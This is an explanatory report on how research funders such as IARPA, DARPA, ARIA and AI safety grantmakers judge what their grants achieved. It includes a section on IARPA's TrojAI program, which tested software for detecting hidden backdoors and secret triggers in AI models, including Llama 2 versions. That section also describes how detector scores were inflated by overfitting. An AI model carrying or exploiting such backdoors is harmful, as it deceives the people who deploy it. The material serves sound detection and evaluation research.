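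The explanations made no sense, and after a long search for errors in their own software, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already covered, and moved the player to new positions. The agent's score collapsed each time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met but had not learned how to play in general. The researchers compared it to an actor who follows a script and can't say what the character would do in an unscripted scene.

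They then tested other learning methods in several games and found the same weakness to varying degrees. Training in many versions of a game helped. In one game, after training in 10,000 versions, one method coped with 90 percent of new versions and another with 80 percent.

This was probably the team's most important finding for AI safety, because it showed that an agent can look skilled in ordinary tests without understanding its task. But nobody had asked for it, and a reviewer who checked only whether the team had delivered explanations of the Amidar agent would have recorded a failure.

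The team's next attempt failed for a different reason. They moved to StarCraft II, a complex strategy game, and asked people to defend a base with an AI helper. People without a background in AI had about an hour to learn how the helper behaved, which was not nearly enough. The team had to simplify the task before the final study.

In that study, people who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours could decide when to hand control of some of their soldiers to the AI. The researchers measured how well they played alone, with the AI but no explanations, and with the AI after explanations from the team's system, CAMEL. The explanations improved participants' understanding of the AI and their results in the game, but the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Some participants learned to position their own soldiers so that the AI would avoid situations in which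 it failed.

The result is encouraging, but the study's design made success easier than it would be in real use. The researchers had planted the AI's faults. One rule made it fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. A fault like that has a short, correct explanation, unlike the Amidar agent's faults. Participants also received a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud before they could explore them freely, which is more help than a busy military analyst might get.

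Even with this preparation, wrong beliefs about the AI were hard to change. Some participants saw a few failures and decided the AI was terrible. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a scared or overwhelmed person. An accurate explanation can therefore fail to help, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

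Druce and colleagues do not name any military user of CAMEL. The clearest later use of the wider program's work is the Explainable AI Toolkit, a public collection of software. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has supported further development of one part of the toolkit for testing AI models. That part highlights the areas of an image that most influenced a model's decision. Funding from a new sponsor is better evidence than a handover alone, but it doesn't establish that anyone in the military made a better decision because of an explanation.

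### GARD

DARPA's GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) dealt with attacks that fool AI models, such as a printed pattern that stops a camera system from recognizing a vehicle. Its results include Armory, free software for testing defenses, and improvements to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM released the toolbox in 2018, before GARD began, so an evaluator can credit GARD only with the improvements it funded. IBM later built an extended version for the Pentagon's AI testers. As with the Explainable AI software, an outsider can confirm that the code exists and who supported it, but not whether a test with it ever kept a vulnerable system out of service.

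### Lessons for Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) borrowed much of its design from DARPA, including programme directors who serve fixed terms and have wide freedom to choose projects. Its Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024 with £59 million, aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Researchers would precisely describe part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must not happen. The AI would then have to prove that its plan keeps the risk below an agreed limit.

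The American audits suggest that ARIA should decide now what will count as a transition. A grid operator might read a report, test the software on old data, pay for a trial, or let the system help run part of the grid. ARIA could count any of these as a transition, but only the last would directly affect the safety of a working grid. If it published a separate count for each, readers would know which one a success rate referred to. It could also follow the Navy's example and check a few years later whether the operator still used the system.

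A proof about an electricity grid covers only the grid that the researchers described. If they left out a type of fault, the real grid can still fail even though the proof is correct. Meeting a milestone that requires only a valid proof would not reveal the omission. An independent team could test the system on faults that its designers had not considered, much as Druce and colleagues tested the Amidar agent by moving the player around the board.

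Plans will also change, which is not in itself a sign of failure. AI has improved so quickly since 2024 that a director who kept every part of the original plan would probably be wasting money. But if ARIA drops a line of work and later reports only on what it completed, its success rate will rise, as in the example of the agency that stopped 50 of its 200 programs. Outsiders can guard against this by saving dated copies of the programme's published aims and funding calls, then checking what became of each one. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't use the act to obtain its internal reviews and have few other ways to find out.

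## How IARPA tests the research it funds

IARPA pays outside testers to measure its researchers' progress while they work, whereas GAO's auditors looked at DARPA's programs after they had ended. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* reports on a 2017 talk by Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director. He said that a quarter of the agency's budget went to testing and evaluation, and that it reviewed its contracts every six months to decide whether to continue them.

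Matheny also said IARPA transferred 70 percent of its work to other agencies. He thought 50 percent would be better, because the higher figure meant IARPA was choosing problems that were too easy. The agency sent Congress counts of its contracts, publications and technology transfers, but he said these were not always what it valued most.

### What a quarter of the budget buys

*Early Stage Research and Technology at U.S. Federal Government Agencies* (Peña, Howieson and colleagues, 2017) reports that IARPA usually funds several teams to solve the same problem. Outside evaluators, typically from federally funded research centers, measure all the teams on the same scale at least every six months, and IARPA then decides which teams to keep funding. By 2017 it had stopped funding about 20 percent of its programs and more than half of its teams.

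A typical unclassified program cost $10 million to $20 million a year, and its manager spent 20 to 25 percent of that, or $2 million to $5 million, on testing. For the invented university group with the $600,000 grant, the same share would be $120,000 to $150,000, which is a lot to spend on checking one group. But several groups can share a test. If four groups with $600,000 each shared one $300,000 test, testing would be 11 percent of the $2.7 million spent on grants and testing together.

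Before a program starts, its manager also defends the plan to IARPA's director and outside advisers for three hours or more. The director often asks the advisers to imagine that it is five years later and the program has failed, and to explain why. The manager must also name possible users, including any who don't want the result. If those users object because the result wouldn't help them, IARPA may spend the money elsewhere, but if they simply dislike change, it may go ahead.

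### What the 70 percent figure means

Published accounts define the 70 percent differently. Government Executive describes it as successful transfer to agencies, while Peña and colleagues describe it as products moving up the research pipeline, which could include a handover to another research group. IARPA also counted signed agreements with user organizations as a measure of success, although an agreement doesn't prove that anyone uses the product.

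The figure may also leave out programs that ended early, as GAO's count of DARPA programs does. If so, and if IARPA stopped 20 percent of its programs, the success rate across all of them would be 56 percent, close to Matheny's target.

Even a true rate of 70 percent wouldn't prove that the problems were easy, because several teams work on each one. If *p* is each team's chance of success and *n* is the number of teams, then:

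**chance that at least one team succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If four teams each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the program would have a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure would be lower, because the teams would probably all fail if the program's central idea was wrong. Still, a funder can succeed often on hard problems by paying for several attempts at each. More than half of IARPA's teams lost their funding, which suggests that many researchers found the problems difficult.

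### TrojAI's sealed tests

The best-documented example of IARPA's testing is TrojAI, a program that began in 2020 and paid teams to build software for finding backdoors in AI models. A backdoor is behavior that someone deliberately hides in a model and that appears only when the model receives a secret trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, so a company that buys or downloads one can't easily detect the problem.

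*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, explains how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors. Reese managed the program for IARPA, and the research teams wrote about their own methods, so the report is not an outside review. But it includes several results that the program had no reason to advertise.

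NIST gave the teams some models labeled as clean or poisoned (containing a backdoor) and kept others secret for a sequestered test. Each team uploaded its detector as a single file that included all the software it needed. NIST's system ran the file on the secret models, on a machine with no internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours.

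NIST kept the secret models from the teams because researchers could have examined each one by hand, and IARPA wanted software that worked without expert help. The sealed format made extra work for the teams, because research code often runs properly only when its author is there to fix it. NIST provided sample code and a small practice server so that teams could find faults early.

Over the whole program, the testers built 19,264 models for these tests, about half of them poisoned.

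| Kind of model | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive | 6,882 | 36% |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 35% |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 13% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 10% |
| Finding objects in images | 918 | 5% |
| Large language models | 194 | 1% |

Large language models probably matter most to today's safety funders, but TrojAI could not start working on them until Meta released suitable ones in 2023. These models also take far more computing power to train.

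### Scores and overfitting

The first leaderboards ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If *q* is the probability that a detector gave to the correct answer, the penalty for that model is:

**penalty = −ln(q)**

Suppose a detector classifies nine models in ten correctly and always reports 99 percent confidence. Its average penalty is 0.47. If its programmers cap its confidence at 90 percent, the penalty falls to 0.33, although the detector still misclassifies the same models. The TrojAI teams quickly learned to do this and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

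The organizers eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Capping the confidence in the example above doesn't change this score.

Researchers could cite the leaderboard as independent evidence. *Cassandra* (2020), a paper about one detector, reproduces the standings from the evening of 10 June 2020, when its method led with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the nearest rival. The researchers chose when to record the standings, but they could not choose the test models or run the test themselves.

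A detector can also score well by learning quirks of the models it trained on, which is called overfitting. To check for this, NIST compared scores on the training models, the secret test models and a second secret set called the holdout. The holdout was necessary because a team that sees its test score after every submission can keep any change that raises the score, even if only by luck.

In a round of image tests from February 2021, detectors often did better on the training models than on the secret ones. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but badly on both secret sets. Judged by training scores alone, its fifth submission was worse, but it did better on the secret sets and passed the target for the round.

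The teams did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout, so there was no sign that they had learned the secret answers through repeated submissions. This comparison covered only a few teams in one round, and NIST could not repeat it in the later rounds on large language models because those rounds had no holdout.

NIST also tested detectors from each of three image rounds on the other two rounds' models. One team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each new round, but another team's final detector did well on the newest models and poorly on the older ones. Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round. A funder that tests its grantees on a single benchmark could easily mistake such tuning for general progress.

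### Perfect scores on twelve models

In April 2024, the teams tried to find backdoors in versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. There were 12 test models, according to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* (2024). Four teams submitted detectors that ranked every backdoored model above every clean one.

If six of the 12 models were poisoned, there are 924 ways to choose which six come top:

**12! ÷ (6! × 6!) = 924**

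A random ranking would therefore have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect. Even 50 random submissions would have only about a 5 percent chance of including a perfect one, so luck is very unlikely to explain why four teams succeeded.

But a detector can get a perfect score on 12 models without being almost always right. One that judges each model correctly 90 percent of the time would get all 12 right in 28 percent of tests. The backdoors in this round were also unusually easy to find, because the poisoned models tended to reveal their secret trigger phrases.

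The evaluators then tried the four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors were too weak for the official test, which required every trigger to work more than 95 percent of the time. The detectors' results now varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. A weak backdoor can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. One that works 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

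Detectors did not always perform much worse on weaker backdoors. In a 2023 round on question-answering models, the evaluators reran every submission, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. That round's official test had 240 models, so its original scores were much more reliable than those from the Llama 2 round.

NIST may release its secret test models after a round ends. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) now lists the 12 Llama 2 test models as available. A new detector with a perfect score on them would be less impressive, because its developers could have studied the models first.

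Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods won't work on today's largest language models, because these models accept too many possible inputs and attacks on them are too subtle.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Late in the program, NIST also tested software for removing backdoors. A repair is no use if it ruins the model, so the main score, called fidelity, combined two measurements:

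**fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of the model's general ability kept**

If a repair cuts a backdoor trigger's success rate from 95 to 19 percent, it reduces that rate by 80 percent. If the model's score on a general knowledge test falls from 60 to 54, the model keeps 90 percent of its original score. The repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

In a published snapshot of the leaderboard for language models, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. The third-best, with 0.45, was called "trojai-example", which is also the name of the sample code that NIST gave the teams. If the entry was that code, four of the other six entries did worse than the sample. A safety funder could learn a lot by including a simple baseline like this in its own tests, at very little extra cost.

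### Who uses the detectors

The final report has a section on commercial and governmental impact, but it names no agency or company that has adopted a TrojAI detector. Most of the section is about the danger of backdoors and how organizations should protect themselves. It also mentions that other DARPA and IARPA programs are looking to continue the work. That could count as moving up the research pipeline, but it isn't evidence that anyone checks models with the software before using them.

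Reese and colleagues call TrojAI's collections of models a standard benchmark in AI safety research. They also admit that the program involved outside researchers less than they had hoped.

IARPA has since opened another route to users. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a scheme that lets agencies choose from vetted products and buy them without starting a new procurement. The scheme focuses especially on cybersecurity and AI security. If an agency bought a backdoor detector this way, that would be good evidence of demand, but an outsider would still have to find out whether the detector came from TrojAI.

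### Accurate forecasts that few analysts used

Forecasts can be tested without hiding the answers from researchers, because nobody can look up what will happen next year. According to Nextgov's *IARPA Leader Rethinks How to Get the Biggest Bang for Research Funds*, Matheny preferred scoring forecasts this way to fitting a model to events that had already happened.

IARPA held a forecasting tournament as part of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE), which ran from 2010 to 2015. Five teams competed to turn many people's probability estimates into accurate forecasts of world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) calls the contest a true tournament because it had public winners and losers. In earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, by contrast, professionals took part only after he promised them anonymity.

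The program's goal was to beat a control group that used the best existing methods by more than 50 percent. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the control group by more than 70 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, can illustrate the size of that gain. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If the control group gives a 60 percent chance to something that then happens, its score is 0.4², or 0.16. A score 70 percent lower is about 0.05, equivalent to a forecast of 78 percent.

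The team trained its forecasters to avoid common errors, had them work in groups, and gave extra weight to those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters. Intelligence agencies circulated the training material among analysts. But when Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), none knew of any attempt to put forecasts from ACE's methods into a finished intelligence report.

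A related project did only slightly better. In 2010, IARPA and another intelligence office launched a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where staff used points to bet on future events. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market.

The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for all the agencies, took over the market but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. Nobody else took over the market, and its funding ran out in 2020.

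The evidence for the market's accuracy is also weaker than the evidence for ACE's. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that the market beat traditional intelligence reports, but Lehner worked at IARPA. Mandel questioned the result in *Too soon to tell*, citing the study's methods and some findings it had left out. He had urged intelligence agencies to consider such methods, so he was not an opponent of forecasting.

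Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations for the lack of use into five groups. Most people gave more than one.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Office politics and incentives | 15 of 25 | No office had the job of getting forecasts into reports, and analysts gained nothing by using them |
| Lack of interest | 14 of 25 | Most major decisions don't depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 percent |
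| Doubts about value | 12 of 25 | One analyst thought the participants were bored people without a real job |
| Difficulty of use | 2 of 25 | Analysts had no time to try something new |
| Lack of transparency | 2 of 25 | Readers couldn't see how the method worked |

Some interviewees also suspected that analysts and managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. Many thought a senior official could have solved most of these problems by asking to see the forecasts.

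The percentages behind this table are less precise than they look. Samotin and colleagues mostly interviewed people with earlier connections to forecasting projects, and took many of the explanations from answers to a different question, about how to help future forecasting projects last. Friedman and Horowitz had both published research with Tetlock and Mellers, so they may have been inclined to treat the lack of use as a mistake by the agencies.

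The agencies may have had a good reason. One interviewee thought the designers should have tried to make analysis more useful instead of more accurate. IARPA's tests could measure only accuracy. An AI safety group could have the same problem if it built an excellent test for a danger but no company had anyone responsible for acting on the results.

Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made ACE's ideas widely known, and members of the team founded a consulting firm, Good Judgment Inc. A reviewer would have to look at books, papers and companies as well as intelligence reports to see that the ideas spread even though the intended customers hardly used the forecasts.

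### When a success becomes secret

Researchers could find out what happened to the prediction market because former users were willing to talk, which is unusual. A government spokesperson explained in Trajectory Magazine's *Success and Failure* (2016) that IARPA's programs are generally unclassified, but most become classified when they pass to the intelligence agencies, so the public seldom hears about the successes. An outsider can follow a program's papers and test scores for years but often can't see how the results are used.

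Failures and commercial successes are easier to see. IARPA ended one program early because the program could not produce the 3D displays it had promised, which several people were meant to view without special glasses. When Google bought the company Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, it obtained face recognition research that IARPA had funded.

In his 2017 talk, Matheny named some transfers to intelligence agencies, including Babel, which adapts speech recognition to a new language within a week, and Aladdin, which searches videos by their content. He suggested that an agency could point to a terrorist cell it had shut down because of Aladdin. Government Executive's account gives no details that a reader could check.

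Secrecy can make a funder look less successful than it is. Suppose IARPA ran 100 programs and agencies adopted the results of 70, but 60 of those results became classified. The public record would contain 10 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 25 percent instead of the actual 70 percent.

Secrecy also makes a lack of public evidence hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some intelligence agency uses a TrojAI detector, and an 80 percent chance that an agency using one would keep it secret. Finding no public sign of use should lower the reviewer's estimate only to about 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

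The same secrecy also hides failures after the handover, because outsiders can't tell whether an agency dropped a tool after a year or its analysts use it every day. IARPA already tells Congress how many technologies it transfers. It could publish that number each year, along with how many of the tools were still in use three years later, without naming any tool or agency.

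## Reviews of past safety grants

Before research begins, IARPA decides how it will test a program. Most AI safety funders haven't done this, so anyone judging their old grants has to start from whatever the grantees left behind. Reviewers have used methods ranging from a quick web search to a panel of professors.

### Twenty-three grants, two years later

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere followed up on grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had at least two years to produce results. For each grant, he briefly searched Google and two forums where people in the field post their work, then judged whether the project had gone as well as expected.

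| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations, and the outcomes of six others are unknown. If Sempere's ratings are right, the true share is between 48 percent, if all six fell short, and 74 percent (17 of 23), if all six went well. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 percent, because the unknown grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others.

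Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. If those are added as unknowns, the share of successful grants could be from 39 to 79 percent.

He followed up with some of the grantees for whom he had found nothing online and learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, though he had first thought such grantees had probably failed. The true share is therefore probably above 48 percent, but nobody can say by how much without asking the rest.

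Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which he found intuitively disappointing. He didn't show the calculation, but he may have counted only the grants that beat expectations, which were six of the 17 with a known outcome, or 35 percent. Also counting the grants that only met expectations raises the rate to 65 percent.

Sempere published only two of his assessments. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he noted that its value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or cause some wider change in society, and he couldn't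 measure those effects. The other assessment covers a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow. Its organizer told Sempere that the grant had kept the center open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, relying largely on the organizer's account.

Sempere showed the full set to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish it, because a mistaken bad review could do a grantee real harm. As a result, outsiders can't check the other 21 ratings.

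He found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. A funder could raise its success rate by favoring such applicants, but this would also favor people who could afford to start without pay.

### A game that never appeared

In the post *Review of past grants*, another outsider went through the same fund's public database and picked out a single failure, a $100,000 grant to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online.

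In the discussion under *Review of past grants*, the person who evaluated the application for the fund agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, although the developer might still publish something. He called this the default outcome for early-stage projects and warned donors not to expect the kind of analysis the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. He wrote that "such analysis does not exist" for work on the long-term future.

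Grantees send the fund progress reports every six months, and someone who handled its grants believed that the developer had worked the promised hours. But the fund hadn't tied payments to results. Agreeing on suitable criteria for doing so could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application.

Even if the game had been finished, it might not have been clear whether the grant was good. Commenters compared it with Universal Paperclips, a game about an AI that puts making paperclips above everything else, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into technical safety work because of Universal Paperclips. Another knew several people who had learned about AI safety ideas from it. A third had played it some months before reading the book that changed their priorities, though the game may have made the book's argument easier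 to accept.

One commenter suggested that the fund spend 2 to 8 percent of its budget on evaluation. For the grants it made from January 2022 to April 2023, 2 percent would have been about $243,000, or $744 per grant. That would pay for phoning every grantee who seems to have disappeared, which may be the most useful step, judging by Sempere's experience.

### The expert review of MIRI

A web search is little help in judging a mathematical proof. In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety. To evaluate MIRI's work, it organized a review much closer to academic peer review.

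MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another new researcher would contribute. Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student to write reviews. One of its program officers, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Afterwards, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

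Four of the five results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible odds on mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi should consider 5 and 3 equally likely. The other result concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the paper on self-reasoning systems, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' view by comparing all five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

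Readers can't tell from this review whether MIRI was unusually unproductive for an organization that spent $1.65 million in 2015, or whether any young theoretical field would have looked as unproductive to the reviewers. The five results were only a sample of MIRI's work, weighted towards new staff, and the graduate student used for comparison was hypothetical. Open Philanthropy also didn't put another safety group's papers through the same process.

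The advisers also doubted that the research would matter much even if it succeeded. They agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has driven most AI progress since then, so events have moved toward the scenario they thought least favorable to MIRI's approach.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and accepted most of the criticism as reasonable. Its main defense was that two of the papers had led directly to a more important result, logical induction. Soares (2016), who ran MIRI, explains how in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One paper had a method for assigning probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never add up to more than 100 percent. The other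 had a method for learning from patterns, such as those in the digits of pi. The simplest versions of the two methods didn't work together, and attempts to combine them produced logical induction. Soares agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own.

Reviewers who read papers one at a time can easily miss value of this kind. Open Philanthropy partly caught it, because logical induction was the fifth result it considered. Dewey and Christiano heard the result presented and wrote reviews, but no outside expert assessed it because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

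Some of the disagreement was about taste. One professor called the researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted to not having read the papers carefully. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that didn't fit established parts of computer science, because nobody else was likely to work on them. When another reviewer complained that a method would be far too slow to run, Soares answered that MIRI wasn't trying to build practical algorithms.

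MIRI had predicted before the review that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the bad reviews were only weak evidence against the research. For example, a donor might think there is a 50 percent chance that the research is valuable, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time if it is and 95 percent of the time if it isn't. After bad reviews, the donor's estimate should fall only to about 46 percent (0.40 ÷ 0.875). But a group whose work was worthless could make the same prediction, and the reviewers praised one of the papers, so they may have been better judges than MIRI expected.

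### Why MIRI got the money anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it called strong reservations. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

Open Philanthropy made the grant to MIRI partly because it doubted its own verdict on the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI drew people into the field and had helped define the alignment problem years before most others took it seriously. Part of the grant paid for the considerable time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

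Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant to MIRI rewarded past work, supported work that might succeed in the future, and compensated MIRI for its time and effort. A later reviewer who asks only whether the grant produced good mathematics would be judging it by a standard Open Philanthropy didn't rely on.

Open Philanthropy then renewed its support for MIRI sooner than expected, with $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher whom the field regards as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy skeptical, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

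A small chance of enormous value can justify a grant that most experts would turn down, so one enthusiastic reviewer can outweigh a dozen lukewarm ones. The new reviewer had also read a stronger result than most of the others had. But a funder that keeps asking will eventually find someone who likes almost anything. If each reviewer had a 5 percent chance of loving worthless work, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one of 13 did.

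### Larks's comparisons

A donor choosing between safety organizations needs a comparison of them, which neither Sempere nor Open Philanthropy made. Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in investment, made one every year from 2016 to 2021. He read the papers each group had produced that year and weighed them against its budget. He also asked whether someone else would have written the papers anyway.

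That last question could change the ranking. In 2016 he thought the work of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was more likely to be useful than MIRI's. But he also thought nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI stopped, and he leaned towards MIRI for his own donation. He disclosed that he had once been an intern there. He called logical induction a very impressive paper, so he disagreed with Open Philanthropy's advisers about both the work and its importance. He published his donation decisions in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

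He concentrated on papers because they were easier to measure than outreach or policy work, so he found it harder to credit groups that mainly did those things. New organizations also did badly because they had little to show yet. He thought this was right for donors without inside knowledge, and that people who knew the founders should fund the early years. MIRI became almost impossible to include after it decided to keep most of its results private.

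In his last review, Larks checked the publications of PhD students who had won Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships in 2018 and 2019. Judging by abstracts, he found that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety in three years, and only two had worked on a paper he considered highly relevant. This record would look worse if the fellowships had been meant only for safety research, but Open Philanthropy had apparently meant them to cover AI more broadly. It also wanted them to build a community, though Larks saw little evidence that the first two groups of fellows worked together.

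By then he had so many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, that he told readers to assume he had one with every organization. He also passed on a warning that Open Philanthropy's size made independent evaluation difficult, because almost everyone who could do it had received Open Philanthropy's money or might want some.

In one early review, Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, pointed out that Larks's reviews had no concrete measure of impact, and asked whether anyone had estimated how far a $10 million donation would reduce the risk of extinction. *GiveWell for AI Safety*, from the same year, describes an attempt to estimate the cost-effectiveness of donations. Its author had spent about 20 hours on the question and expected to reach quite different conclusions after 100.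 The nearest successor to Larks's series, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, surveys who is working on what, but isn't mainly meant to direct donations.

### Judging the people who choose the grants

A small donor can avoid comparing research groups by giving to a fund, but then someone has to judge the fund. Townsend (2023) evaluated one for Giving What We Can, which advises donors, in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*. He had private access to the reasoning behind several grants. He approved of Longview's process, which considers each project's likely effects, what experts think of it and whether another funder would pay for it.

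The evaluation covers the quality of Longview's decisions much more than their results. The team could spend only about ten working days on each organization, and much of that went to planning and correspondence. It saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so it couldn't tell whether Longview was turning down better projects than it chose. Giving What We Can had also started the fund and written its publicity, as Townsend disclosed.

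Townsend found no clear reason to prefer either Longview's fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, and Giving What We Can planned to split its own fund's money equally between them. This gave donors little help in choosing. He noted that experts in the field often disagree about whether a particular grant did good or harm.

### Funders that review their own grants

Funders know more than outsiders about what they were trying to achieve, but they also have a stake in how their grants are judged. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), Richardson assessed projects that experts had funded with budgets from Manifund, his employer. He called his judgments "low-confidence hot takes".

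One of Richardson's successes is the early grant to the research group Timaeus. It was meant to test whether a new way of studying how AI models develop during training was worth pursuing, so a clear negative result could also have counted as a success. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found money elsewhere. Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland says the grant let the team start months earlier and helped it win later funding. It is therefore much more believable that the grant added months of research than that it created the organization.

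He also counts $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast that had been running on $35,000 a year. Its audience on Substack grew from 26,000 to 51,000 after the first grant. Interest in Chinese AI was growing rapidly at the same time, so some of the new readers would surely have come without the grant.

The third example is a 2024 update to the *Shallow review*, which got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the original. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for a polished version for policymakers, so it never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the two experts who funded the update through Manifund, was less enthusiastic about the result than Richardson. Richardson said he would still have supported the grant if he had known how it would turn out. An outsider comparing the results with the original proposal might have judged the grant a partial failure.

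These judgments can affect future grants. Manifund argues that one advantage of its system is being able to give bigger budgets to people whose past choices turned out well. To do this, it has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and a generous reviewer would reward almost everyone.

Funders can also ask grantees to report on their own projects. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects reports from projects the blog had funded, in AI safety and many other subjects. Six of the first 24 projects listed, or a quarter, had sent no new update, almost the same share as in Sempere's review. Some grantees may not have seen the request, because many of the emails went to spam.

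Several replies don't fit the labels "success" and "failure". One team had planned software to check the design of drug trials, then switched to AI safety after the release of GPT-4. The blog's author almost always approves of such switches, but he still wondered what the original project might have achieved. Another grantee found that his neuroscience project would need more money than the program could offer, and returned the grant. The project failed, but the money became available for something else.

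The funder behind Astral Codex Ten's grants was sometimes unsure what even a completed project had achieved. One grant led to a published survey of attitudes towards medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He liked the paper but couldn't tell whether it would change anyone's mind. He also hadn't noticed that a group he funded to repeat psychology experiments had been running for years and had tested eleven papers. When an outsider finds no sign of a project, the funder may not know any more about it.

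The largest funders may know much more than they publish. Coefficient Giving, for example, has not released its investigations of MATS. In the summer of 2026, shortly before the Long-Term Future Fund closed, Manifund noted that the fund had not posted a payout report "in a long time".

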